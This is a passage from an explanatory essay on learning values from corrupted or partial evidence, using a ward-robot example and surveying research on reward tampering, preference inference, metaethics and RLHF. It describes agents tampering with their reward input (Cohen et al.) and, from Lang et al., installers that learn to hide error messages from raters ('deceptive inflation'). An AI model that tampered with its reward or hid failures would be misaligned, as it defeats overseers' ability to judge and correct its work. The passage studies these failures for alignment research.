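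Everitt and colleagues use this condition to compare sources of evidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets it only if there is no corruption. Stories can meet it, since an agent can hear a story about almost any situation from almost anywhere. Careful human evaluations can also meet it, if the agent receives them after returning to a laboratory where its sensors work.

An assistance game, in which a human and an AI share an objective that only the human knows at the start, offers less protection. The AI watches what the person does in the current situation, so it learns mostly about situations within easy reach. In one example, the AI always perceives the person trying to stay in a certain state and failing half the time. But the person may be trying to leave and succeeding half the time, while the AI misperceives the action. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the second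 is true but the AI thinks its perception rarely fails, it will keep them both in a state the person dislikes. Everitt and colleagues add that this failure takes a more elaborate set-up than the shower example, so assistance games may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learning.

When no better evidence is available, they suggest a quantilizing agent, which picks a state at random from those with observed reward above a threshold. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 points per step under the same favorable assumptions, compared with almost 1 for the agents in the second theorem. The coin toss between the two drugs helps for the same reason, but it can't help much with only two options.

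Designers still have to supply the number $q$ or the list of safe states, because an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. Counting reports works only if their errors are independent, so five nurses who rely on the same alarm provide no more protection than the alarm. The errors in much evidence about moral objectives aren't independent, because a prejudice can appear in every story a culture tells. Everitt and colleagues consider their assumption natural for sensor failures, which depend on where the agent is, but say human irrationality probably needs different assumptions.

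### The world or the number

The reports an agent receives can be ambiguous even if all of them so far have been true. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that when people send an agent a large reward to show that they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this.

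In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the idea with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. This assumes away the problem of measuring goodness. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. At least two hypotheses fit the agent's history:

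- The reward is the number on the box.
- The reward is the number that reaches the agent through the camera.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The first hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4 and the second predicts 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward comes through the camera. The test therefore supports the second, unintended hypothesis, and the agent has to tamper with its reward to run it.

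A designer could add a third hypothesis, that the box is what matters and the camera's reading is now false. This also predicts that the agent will receive a 1, so the test can't distinguish it from the second hypothesis. The agent can still consider the intended objective possible only if it already allows that its reward may be a false report, and even then the signals never provide evidence for that objective over the second hypothesis.

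According to Cohen, nobody has a clear way to turn a typed goal such as "make the world better", together with the agent's actions and observations, into a program that does what the text means. Language models do act on typed instructions, but training on human ratings shapes how they do so, and those ratings are signals with the same ambiguity.

Whether an agent would run the test depends partly on how far ahead it plans. Suppose it earns 0.7 points per step without tampering, gives the unintended hypothesis a probability of 1%, and would earn 1 point per step by tampering if that hypothesis were right. It would lose at most 0.7 points by running the test. Over $n$ later steps, the expected gain is $0.01\times0.3\times n$, so the test is worthwhile once $n$ exceeds 233. An agent that plans only 20 steps ahead would expect to gain just 0.06 points, so it would leave the camera alone.

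Cohen and colleagues conclude that sufficiently advanced agents would probably intervene in their own reward. Their argument has six premises, and each is open to objections:

- An advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as people do. Critics reply that an agent may think of the unintended hypothesis without wanting to act on it, just as Hibbard foresees what methamphetamine would do to his motives and avoids it. Cohen answers that an agent can't master unfamiliar tasks quickly unless it looks for whatever produces reward.
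- The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. Designers can avoid this by making an agent pessimistic about anything unfamiliar or keeping it close to human behaviour. Cohen worries that the second approach would limit what the agent can do.
- The agent has no large built-in bias against the unintended hypothesis. A program that has only ever seen chess boards might have one, since "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a description of the computer that records the win. Cohen expects the bias to shrink in agents that work in the physical world, because they need to model cameras and computers anyway.
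- Testing the hypotheses costs little. This fails for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead, and an agent that has stopped learning has no use for the test.
- An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Designers could provide such an argument by sealing the computer and its operator in a room until the task is over.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. Critics can accept this and still doubt that anyone will build an agent so much more capable than the people guarding its reward.

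The ambiguity would exist even if all six premises were false, because it only requires that both hypotheses fit the same signals. The premises are needed to show that an agent would act on the ambiguity and succeed. The assumptions about bias and about what an agent would lose by testing seem the weakest, since both depend on designers' choices. Whether present systems pursue reward in this way is an empirical question.

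The argument also applies only to agents that plan towards a goal they learn from signals. A system that only imitates people doesn't need to know what they ultimately value. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten human extinction.

### Values and mistakes

An agent could ignore reward numbers and infer the objective from what people do, but behaviour depends on people's mistakes as well as their values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied an agent that already knows what a person would do in every situation and so can learn nothing from further observation.

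One model describes a person as a pair $(p,R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and the planner $p$, which includes all the person's biases, turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$. The agent knows $\pi$ and has to find a pair for which $p(R)=\pi$. Every reward function fits, because some planner will always turn it into the observed behaviour. For example, if a patient always takes a half dose of painkiller, at least three explanations fit.

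| What the patient wants | How the patient chooses |
|---|---|
| The half dose | Always picks the best option |
| Anything except the half dose | Always picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the half dose regardless |

The Boltzmann model has the same problem, because changing the sign of both the reliability $\beta$ and the reward $r$ leaves every probability the same. Researchers avoid this by requiring $\beta$ to be positive, which assumes that people tend to choose what is good for them.

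Scientists often choose the simplest of several rival explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and showed that the principle doesn't help here. Given a full description of someone's behaviour, a very short program can produce each explanation in the table. For the first, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit. Any plausible explanation also has a reversed version, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to fail, and producing it adds only two minus signs to the program.

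These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the right explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Whether or not the conjecture is true, Occam's razor can't pick the right explanation over its reversed twin.

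If people always chose perfectly, watching them in enough different environments would reveal their reward function, except for its scale and zero point. But if we don't know how people turn their goals into choices, varied observations don't settle what those goals are, and the loss from choosing the wrong explanation of their behavior can be nearly as large as possible.

People constantly judge each other's motives, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An agent can't learn these from observation alone. A designer could assume that people usually do better than chance by their own standards, which would exclude the reversed twin, but the agent could still treat every mistake as a preference. If a parent keeps shouting at a child, the agent needs a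 further assumption to decide whether the parent values shouting or is failing to be patient.

Asking the parent provides useful evidence, but the agent has to interpret the answer, as it does any other behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of questions changed what people said about their values, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. They still see "no reason for despair", because a few modest assumptions might let an agent infer the rest from data. That seems plausible, but someone has to choose the assumptions, and behaviour alone can't justify them.

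### Ends and means

An agent can misread people's choices even when they choose well. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like their taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. If health is her reason, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream.

Marklund and colleagues analyse a common way of learning rewards, in which a person sees two short sequences of events and chooses the better one. The method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within each sequence, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. In the paper's model, they judge a sequence by its rewards plus the value $V^*$ of its final state, meaning the future reward they can expect from there.

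Suppose each comparison offers two single steps from the same starting point. The starting point's reward is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the person's choice depends on the values of the two states that follow. The method interprets these values as immediate rewards. If the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant:

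$$\hat r(s)=V^*(s)+\text{constant}$$

More data of this kind only makes the method more certain of the wrong answer.

The resulting behaviour can be very bad. Marklund and colleagues use a world with three states, which could represent the days of a patient recovering from an operation. An ordinary day is worth 0. A day of painful exercise is worth −1 but leads to a day of walking in the garden, worth 20, after which ordinary days return. On each ordinary day, the patient has a one in fifteen chance of being fit enough to exercise the next day. The robot can also keep the patient exercising for any number of days.

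| State | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 |
| Painful exercise | −1 | 16.8 |
| Walking in the garden | 20 | 18.9 |

Under the true reward, the best policy goes through the whole cycle, which takes 17 days on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per day. Under the learned reward, the same cycle earns only 2.1 points per day, while endless exercise earns 16.8. The robot therefore keeps the patient in painful exercise forever, the worst possible outcome under the true reward. With these numbers, the robot makes the same mistake even if its reward is only 13% value and 87% true reward.

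Marklund and colleagues proved their results on severe misalignment only for this small world. They expect similar failures where the best states are hard to revisit and a useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. Longer sequences would give the method a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the failure. They warn that their exact definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings.

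Unlike the ambiguity about mistakes, this one can be resolved, because the choices in the example contain enough information to recover the true rewards. If the robot knows that it has learned values rather than rewards, and knows how each state leads to the next, it can subtract the expected value of the next day from the value of the present one. This gives −1.1 for an ordinary day, −2.1 for exercise and 18.9 for walking. Subtracting the figure for an ordinary day from each gives the true rewards of 0, −1 and 20.

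The calculation works only if the patient's expectations are correct. If the patient chooses an exercise in the false belief that it helps, the robot's subtraction will make the exercise look enjoyable. The robot then needs information about the patient's beliefs as well as their choices, so it must again separate values from mistakes.

### Rewards the agent never receives

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) examines how well an agent can do when it must actively find out what its reward is, rather than learn only from the signals it happens to get. The agent doesn't perceive its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment through an experiment, which may involve some loss. Its objective is therefore no longer a function of the signals it has received. Kosoy defines a new object, the instrumental reward function, in two equivalent ways. She also proves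 a regret bound, which limits how much the agent loses compared with the best policy.

In the two-drug example, suppose the robot can give up 5 points to have a nurse examine a patient and find out whether drug A has relieved the pain. It gives drug A to the first patient, asks for the examination, and then uses whichever drug works for every later patient. It loses at most 6 points, 5 for the examination and 1 if the first patient got the wrong drug. Over 100 patients, that is at most 0.06 points each, and the average keeps falling as more patients arrive. Without the examination, the worst-case loss stays at half a point per patient. The robot doesn't need to observe the reward every time, as long as it can learn enough about the reward to act well when it isn't observing.

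*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) formally models similar situations, in which an agent may need to ask a human to supervise it or switch on a monitoring system before it can see its reward. The rewards still count when nobody is monitoring.

A standard method of exploration can fail when an agent can't always see its rewards. Many learning programs are optimistic, meaning they treat untried actions as good until they observe rewards that show otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large coin far away. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which brings negative rewards. The best policy is to ignore the button and collect the large coin, but the agent can't discover this without pushing the button. An optimistic agent may avoid the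 button because of the penalty and so never correct its guesses about the coins. To find the best policy, it has to value information for its own sake, at least for a while.

This is an encouraging answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, because it shows that an agent can pursue a moral objective well even if the objective doesn't appear in every signal. It assumes an experiment whose result the agent can trust, so it doesn't refute the theorem. If the robot can influence the nurse, or if the nurse also judges pain by movement, the examination may give the same result for both drugs, and the robot would again have to choose between them at random.

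## Whether observations can show what is morally valuable

Even a perfect pain sensor would not determine how the ward robot should weigh pain relief against alertness. Two robots can both predict that a full dose of painkiller will end the pain and leave the patient drowsy, and still act differently. A robot that values relief at 3 points and alertness at 2 gives the dose, while a robot with those values reversed withholds it. In practice, the robots may also misjudge the patient's pain.

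### Pain as a hidden state

Pain is harder to check than most hidden states. Someone who doubts a photograph of an apricot can pick up the apricot, but nobody except the patient can feel the patient's pain. A nurse infers it from groans, a raised pulse and what the patient tells her. Philosophers call the difficulty of knowing what another being feels, or whether it feels anything, the problem of other minds. A common answer is an argument from analogy. I groan when I am in pain, and other people resemble me, so they are probably in pain when they groan.

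The ward's error rates already rely on such an inference. To find out that the alarm sounds in 90% of pain cases, somebody had to decide which patients were in pain, presumably by asking them. For newborns and heavily sedated patients, who can't answer, designers have to assume that rates measured on other people still apply. Suppose a pulse monitor sounds 80% of the time in sedated patients who feel pain, and also 80% of the time in those whose bodies react without any feeling. If the probability of pain was 0.30 beforehand, it is the same afterwards:

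$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.8\times0.7}=0.30$$

Behaviour can also reflect a different part of experience from the one that matters morally. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites research showing that wanting and liking involve distinct processes in the brain, and that some interventions suppress one without affecting the other. A patient who keeps pressing the button on a morphine pump clearly wants the drug, but a robot that counts the presses may be measuring craving rather than how much better the drug makes the patient feel.

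These are hard problems of inference, but pain at least causes some of what the nurse observes. It is much less clear whether moral facts cause anything people observe.

### The cat and the proton

The philosopher Gilbert Harman set out the difficulty in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977). He compares two people who each make an immediate judgement. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees children set fire to a cat, and thinks it is wrong.

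Harman accepts that the moral judgement depends on the observer's beliefs. The physicist's judgement does too, since he couldn't see a trail as a proton's without knowing some physics. Harman also accepts that people can test moral principles against their judgements of particular cases. For example, the principle that it is better for five people to live and one to die than the reverse fits the judgement that a doctor should save five accident victims rather than one who needs all her attention, but it conflicts with the judgement that she shouldn't cut up a healthy man to save five patients with his organs.

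The two judgements differ in what explains them. A proton caused the trail, and light from the trail reached the physicist's eye. If his training alone would have made him think "proton" with no proton there, his thought would not be evidence of one. To explain the other observer's thought, we need the children, the petrol, the cat and the observer's moral outlook. Adding that the act really was wrong doesn't seem to improve the explanation. Harman replies that even if the children did it "because it is wrong", the cause was probably their belief that it was wrong. He concludes that morality, considered as a theory that explains things, seems to be "cut off from observation". This conclusion doesn't apply to mathematics, because although nobody perceives the number 12, physicists need numbers to explain what they observe, so their observations support mathematics indirectly.

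Pain passes this test, as the proton does, because it helps to explain the groan. The claim that relieving pain matters more than keeping a clear head doesn't seem to explain anything the nurse or the robot observes.

Harman took seriously moral nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts, but he didn't think it followed automatically. Facts about the average American never explain why anyone observes anything, yet we have evidence for them because they reduce to facts about individual Americans. Moral facts might similarly reduce to facts about interests, roles and functions. For example, a good watch keeps accurate time, and its accuracy explains why it agrees with the radio. But Harman found it hard to extend this to Room 306, where five patients' interests conflict with one man's. The same difficulty arises on the ward within a single patient, whose interest in relief conflicts with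 an interest in staying alert.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman in the 1980s by pointing out that people often use moral facts in explanations. One of his examples is that Hitler ordered mass extermination because he was morally depraved. According to lecture notes from Harvard University (2022), Harman's crucial claim is that moral facts aren't needed to explain any non-moral fact, and Hitler's order is a non-moral fact.

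Sturgeon also proposed a test, which a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) quotes. If an assumption is completely irrelevant to the explanation of a fact, the fact would have held even if the assumption had been false. If Hitler hadn't been depraved, he wouldn't have given the order, so his depravity seems relevant. The wrongness of what the children did to the cat also seems relevant, because for their act not to have been wrong, they would have had to be doing something else, such as washing the cat, and the observer wouldn't have condemned that.

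Harman's defenders can answer that psychological facts are enough to explain what people do. Course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* illustrate this with another of Sturgeon's cases, that of Midshipman Woodworth, who failed people he was supposed to help. His vanity, indecision and indifference to them explain what he did without the further claim that he was a bad person. For Sturgeon, those traits are what made him a bad person, so anyone who cites them has already cited a moral fact. The two sides can agree on everything Woodworth thought and did and still disagree about whether citing his traits means citing a moral fact.

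A more difficult objection supposes that the children burn the cat exactly as before, but that cruelty isn't wrong. The observer would still have condemned them. Sturgeon answers that a false scientific theory misleads observers in the same way, and Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2021) covers his answer. If physicists were wrong about what makes vapor trails, the man at the cloud chamber would still have thought "proton".

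This is a good answer to the charge that only ethics relies on background theory, but it helps less with choosing a theory. A false theory of protons will probably fail some later experiment, because it predicts different readings from the true one. But two moral theories can agree about every non-moral fact, including what everyone will think and do, in which case they will always predict the same readings.

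### An open debate

The counterfactual test, one reply to Harman, has limits, which *Moral explanation* (Majors, 2007) surveys along with other replies. A fact can seem to pass the test merely because it accompanies a cause. For example, if the barometer hadn't fallen, there would probably have been no storm, but a falling barometer doesn't cause storms.

Many philosophers who press challenges like Harman's now direct them only at non-naturalists, who think moral facts are of a separate kind from natural facts. Naturalists hold that moral facts are among the natural facts that science can investigate, and that they don't depend on anyone's attitudes. This may be the most popular view of what moral facts are, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006, revised 2024). Naturalists can agree that natural facts explain our moral beliefs and add that some of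 those facts are moral ones. The naturalist David Copp argues that to be good is to promote social cooperation. If he is right, and evolution inclined people to approve of whatever helps them cooperate, then the goodness of those things explains why people judge them good.

Copp's answer works only if he has identified goodness correctly. G. E. Moore's open question argument (1903) casts doubt on any such identification, because someone can grant that an act promotes cooperation and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Most philosophers think this argument defeats naturalists who define the word "good", but not those who claim to have discovered what goodness is, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. A more recent objection is that moral facts give people reasons to act, whereas natural facts are only about how things are.

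Sinclair argues that we can't use moral explanations to decide between expressivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes, and its rivals. Even if Sturgeon's examples succeeded completely, they wouldn't settle what moral judgements are. Schechter, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, separates Harman's challenge from the reliability challenge, which asks realists to explain how people come to be reliable about moral truths. A designer who trains a robot on people's moral judgements also needs to explain this if she wants the robot to learn what is right as well as what people think is right.

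### What the dispute means for a value learner

Let $s$ be a complete description of the non-moral world, including everyone's psychology. Let $o$ be a signal and $m$ a moral claim, such as "relief outweighs alertness". If $s$ already predicts the signal as well as anything can, then

$$P(m\mid o)=\sum_s P(m\mid s)\,P(s\mid o)$$

Harman could accept this formula because he thinks moral facts add nothing to the explanation of a signal. Naturalists can accept it because a complete $s$ already contains the facts they count as moral. The formula has the same form as Armstrong and colleagues' condition for a learning process that the agent can't influence.

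Signals affect only the last term. An alarm raises the probability that the patient is in pain, but if the robot gives $m$ a probability of one half whether or not the patient is in pain, that probability stays at one half after any number of alarms. The other term, $P(m\mid s)$, links facts to values. A naturalist thinks there is a correct link for designers to find, and a nihilist thinks there isn't. Either way, the robot has to start with some link, which is why Dewey's value learner needs its designers to specify what counts as evidence about value.

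Ordinary signals can be very informative once designers have supplied a link. For example, if the designers decide that relief outweighs alertness whenever the patient would prefer relief after thinking it over, everything the robot learns about the patient's thinking becomes evidence about $m$.

### Choosing what counts as evidence

Designers could link value to what people choose, what they say, what they approve of, or what they would endorse on reflection. For a hypothetical patient, each of these rules leads to a different objective.

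| Evidence about value | What the robot finds | Objective it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | The patient presses for a full dose every evening | Give a full dose every evening |
| Statements | The patient says that staying alert matters most | Give a half dose every evening |
| Approval | The patient gives the best ratings to evenings when the nurse decided | Let the nurse decide |
| Endorsement on reflection | After thinking it over, the patient would want full doses except before visits | Give a full dose except before visits |

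More data interpreted under one rule makes the robot more confident in that rule's answer without bringing it closer to the answers other rules would give. The robot could combine evidence from many kinds of behaviour, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan do by treating them all as choices, but their method assumes that a single reward explains them all. The patient may have several aims, or one aim and some bad habits, and the robot can't tell values from mistakes by behaviour alone.

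Sotala argues that choices are a poor definition of value because they leave out what happens inside the person. In one experiment, children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the larger tray although they understand the rule, and it would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Past choices also don't show how values extend to new situations. For example, American law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, but Congress made the airways public after the invention of the aeroplane. Sotala argues that a record of earlier preferences, without the reasons behind them, couldn't have supported that decision.

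He suggests looking at feelings instead. In his account, a human value is a concept that covers situations in which a person has received rewards, and which the person has come to value for its own sake. The brain stores at least part of this value as affect, the positive or negative feeling that comes with the concept. A value learner would:

- find out what rewards the person, such as food, freedom from pain, pleasant emotions and moral intuitions;
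- map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to each;
- use the map to rank outcomes, and for unfamiliar outcomes predict how rewarding the person would find living in them.

On the ward, the map might attach strong positive feelings both to relief and to a lucid afternoon with the patient's daughter. Sotala expects such conflicts and proposes that the robot predict how the person would resolve them. He draws on Jonathan Haidt's work in moral psychology, in which people look at a dilemma from several sides until one answer feels right. The answer may depend on the order in which the person considers the dilemmas. If several outcomes are possible, Sotala would let the robot nudge the person towards values that are easier to satisfy, provided the person's present values approve. The same condition would stop the robot from rewriting the person's brain.

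Without that check, the robot would have the motive Armstrong described, to steer people towards an easy objective. But the robot applies the check using its own map of the patient's feelings, so the check fails if the map wrongly shows that the patient welcomes nudging.

Sotala acknowledges other gaps. He calls his emphasis on liking over wanting a preliminary conjecture. The account doesn't yet make new predictions, and it doesn't fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. It also wouldn't have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas.

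Feelings also depend on upbringing. In Haidt's example of the Indian state of Orissa, custom divides temples into zones of increasing purity, and children who grow up with such rules may find them self-evident. A robot that learns values from people's feelings will learn their feelings about temple purity as readily as their horror of cruelty. This is acceptable if the designer wants the robot to serve what a person values, but if she wants it to do what is right, she needs a further reason to trust the feelings. A follower of Copp would tell her to study cooperation instead.

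### When it pays to clarify one's values

So far the robot has been uncertain about the patient's values, but the patient may not have worked them out either. According to a classic theorem in decision theory, free information about the world never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart for clarifying one's values, which they model as splitting an option into finer versions and working out how good each one is.

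Suppose the patient values "take the full dose" at 5 and everything else at less. They then notice that they could take it at noon or at bedtime, and before this they were equally likely to do either. They expect that reflection will raise one version's score and lower the other's by the same amount, but they don't know which is better or by how much. If the amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the better version scores 6 on average. The average of the two versions is still 5, but the patient can choose the better one after reflecting.

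In the theorem, $U_0(A)$ is the present value of the best option $A$, the two versions will have values $u_1$ and $u_2$ after reflection, and $q$ is the probability of the first version if the agent does $A$. The main assumption is a reflection principle:

$$U_0(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[q\,u_1+(1-q)\,u_2\right]$$

It requires the agent not to expect reflection to move the value of $A$ in any particular direction. London and Mohseni also assume that the agent is genuinely uncertain about the result, so that a tie between the versions has probability zero, and that reflection is free. Then

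$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(u_1,u_2)\right]>U_0(A)$$

and clarifying one's values has strictly positive expected value. If each round of reflection has a fixed cost and the gains shrink, the agent should continue for as long as the next gain is larger than the cost. With expected gains of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a cost of 0.3, the patient should reflect twice, for a net gain of 0.9.

Reflection can sometimes remove a dilemma without settling how to weigh the values in it. Suppose a patient scores the full dose 8 for comfort and 4 for alertness, and the half dose 5 and 7. After reflection, the patient scores a noon dose 7 and 0, and a bedtime dose 9 and 8. The bedtime dose is best on both counts, so nobody has to decide how much comfort a unit of alertness is worth. London and Mohseni prove only that this has some chance of happening if the agent's uncertainty allows for such an option.

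London and Mohseni find a similar effect between people. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they realize that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. London and Mohseni prove that in a simple two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, both players can expect to gain in the best equilibrium when one of them refines an option. The proof assumes that the refinement changes the two players' payoffs independently, so it doesn't apply to games such as chess, whose rules keep the players' interests opposed.

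These results don't depend on whether there are moral facts, because the theorem measures the gain by the agent's own later scores. If the patient's scores for noon and bedtime reflected only a passing mood, the calculation would still show an improvement from 5 to 6, although the patient would be no better off. The reflection principle doesn't rule this out, since moods that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it don't change the average. The patient, or a robot reflecting on the patient's behalf, needs some other reason to think the later scores are better than the earlier ones.

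## What happens when the human teachers also see only part of the world

An agent that learns values from people can mistake their factual errors for values. Suppose a nurse confuses a drug that stops movement with a painkiller and gives it to restless patients. A robot that assumes she knows what the drug does will conclude that she wants patients to lie still, although she is trying to relieve their pain. Her ratings also depend on her beliefs. If she praises the robot for a quiet night, she does so because she believes the patients were comfortable, and they may not have been.

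### Choices based on false beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Most early algorithms assumed that the expert could see the true state of the world. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, presented algorithms for experts who act in a POMDP and so must rely on beliefs about the state. Their shorter conference paper extended a classic algorithm by Ng and Russell to this setting. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) also covers cases where the expert and the learner have different information.

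An expert's beliefs can be false as well as uncertain. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and planning habits together. For many possible combinations of these, the program calculates how likely the person would be to act as observed, then applies Bayes' rule. In one example, someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café. They may be avoiding the temptation of a doughnut shop on the shorter route. But if a noodle shop in the area is closed, they may have wanted noodles without knowing it was closed.

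Suppose a woman is equally likely to prefer noodles or the café, and equally likely to think the noodle shop is open or to know it is closed. She heads for the noodle shop with probability 0.9 if she wants noodles and thinks it is open, and with probability 0.1 in the other three cases. If she heads there, the probability that she prefers noodles is

$$\frac{0.9+0.1}{0.9+0.1+0.1+0.1}\approx0.83$$

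An observer who assumes the woman knows about the closure gives this walk a probability of 0.1 whatever she prefers. The walk therefore looks like a random mistake, and the observer's probability for her preference stays at 0.5.

Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain the behaviour of characters like these. Like the program, the participants tended to cite systematic causes, such as temptation or a false belief, rather than random error. But several explanations often fit the same few actions, so an observer may need separate evidence about what the person knew.

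### What a rater appears to want

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in RLHF. The agent observes the whole state of the world, but the person rating it sees only part, like the nurse who rates the robot's overnight work from a morning summary.

Let $s$ be the full sequence of states during one attempt at a task, and let $o$ be what the rater observes of it, such as a log file. The return $G(s)$ is the total true reward. The rater's beliefs form a matrix $B$ with a row for each $o$ and a column for each $s$. The entry $B(s\mid o)$ is the probability she gives to $s$ after observing $o$. To her, the attempt appears to be worth

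$$(BG)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

Lang and colleagues assume that she compares attempts by the Boltzmann model, using these apparent values. Standard RLHF skips this step and treats her as if she had judged $s$ itself. If each $s$ always produces the same observation $O(s)$, unlimited comparisons will therefore teach the system the return as it looks to her, up to a constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=(BG)(O(s))$$

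If the human teacher could see everything, the same comparisons would determine the true return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

Suppose a program installs software and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 1 and failure −1. When the log contains no error message, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded, so a clean log appears to be worth $0.8\times1+0.2\times(-1)=0.6$. When the log contains an error message, she knows that the installation failed.

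| | True value | Apparent value if the program shows errors | Apparent value if it hides errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Failure | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

Both versions of the program are worth 0, but RLHF favours the one that hides its errors. More ratings or a lower $\beta$ would not correct this, because the rater's mistake always favours the same version.

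The rater makes this mistake because she uses one belief for both versions of the program. If she knew that the program showed its errors, a clean log would mean certain success and appear to be worth 1. If she knew that it hid them, a clean log would mean a 50% chance of success and appear to be worth 0. Each version's apparent value would then average 0. Lang and colleagues find that the apparent and true averages always agree when the rater knows the agent's exact policy and reasons perfectly, but they call this case unrealistic.

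### Inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues divide the rater's errors into two kinds:

$$E^+(s)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^-(s)=\max\big(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

Overestimation is how much better an attempt looks to the rater than it is, and underestimation is how much worse it looks. Both versions of the installer have an average underestimation of 0.2, because the rater is never sure that a successful attempt succeeded. The version that shows errors has no overestimation, while the version that hides them has an average of 0.8, because half its attempts are failures that look 1.6 points better than they are.

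The paper then defines two kinds of bad behaviour, each by comparison with a reference policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of a policy $\pi$, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent return.

- Deceptive inflation: the policy raises both the average overestimation and $J_{\text{obs}}$. The installer that hides errors does this.
- Overjustification: the policy lowers the average underestimation but also lowers $J$. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

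Their main theorem is that, when observations are deterministic, RLHF produces at least one of these whenever it goes wrong. More precisely, if a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ is best by apparent return but not by true return, and a policy $\pi^*$ is best by true return but not by apparent return, then $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to $\pi^*$.

The reason is short. For any policy, overestimation minus underestimation equals the gap between apparent and true return:

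$$\overline{E}^+(\pi)-\overline{E}^-(\pi)=J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

The policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than $\pi^*$, so its apparent return minus its true return is larger. This means that overestimation has gone up or underestimation has gone down. An increase in overestimation is deceptive inflation here because the apparent return is also higher, and a decrease in underestimation is overjustification because the true return is also lower.

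This argument also covers an agent that sees only part of the state, as long as the two policies are the best ones available to that agent. The installer can learn to hide errors without ever knowing whether an installation failed, because it switches off the error messages beforehand. The word "deceptive" doesn't imply intent here, because the definition refers only to averages.

### Four trained installers

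Lang and colleagues tested these ideas with two simulated tasks. In the first, the agent has installed a graphics driver and can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics chips. Compared with stopping, success is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the agent either stopped or hid a failure. If she assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure, her expected score for that log is $-6p$. She therefore rates a hidden failure above a visible one when $-6p>-5$, or when $p$ is below about 0.83.

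In the second task, the agent can install NumPy, a package for numerical work. Success is worth 5 points and failure −1. The ordinary log records only failures, so if it is empty, the agent either succeeded or never tried. A longer log also records successes, but the rater dislikes reading it, so each success logged this way is worth one point less.

The table shows the four cases for which Lang and colleagues trained agents. The numbers in brackets are average true values compared with not trying.

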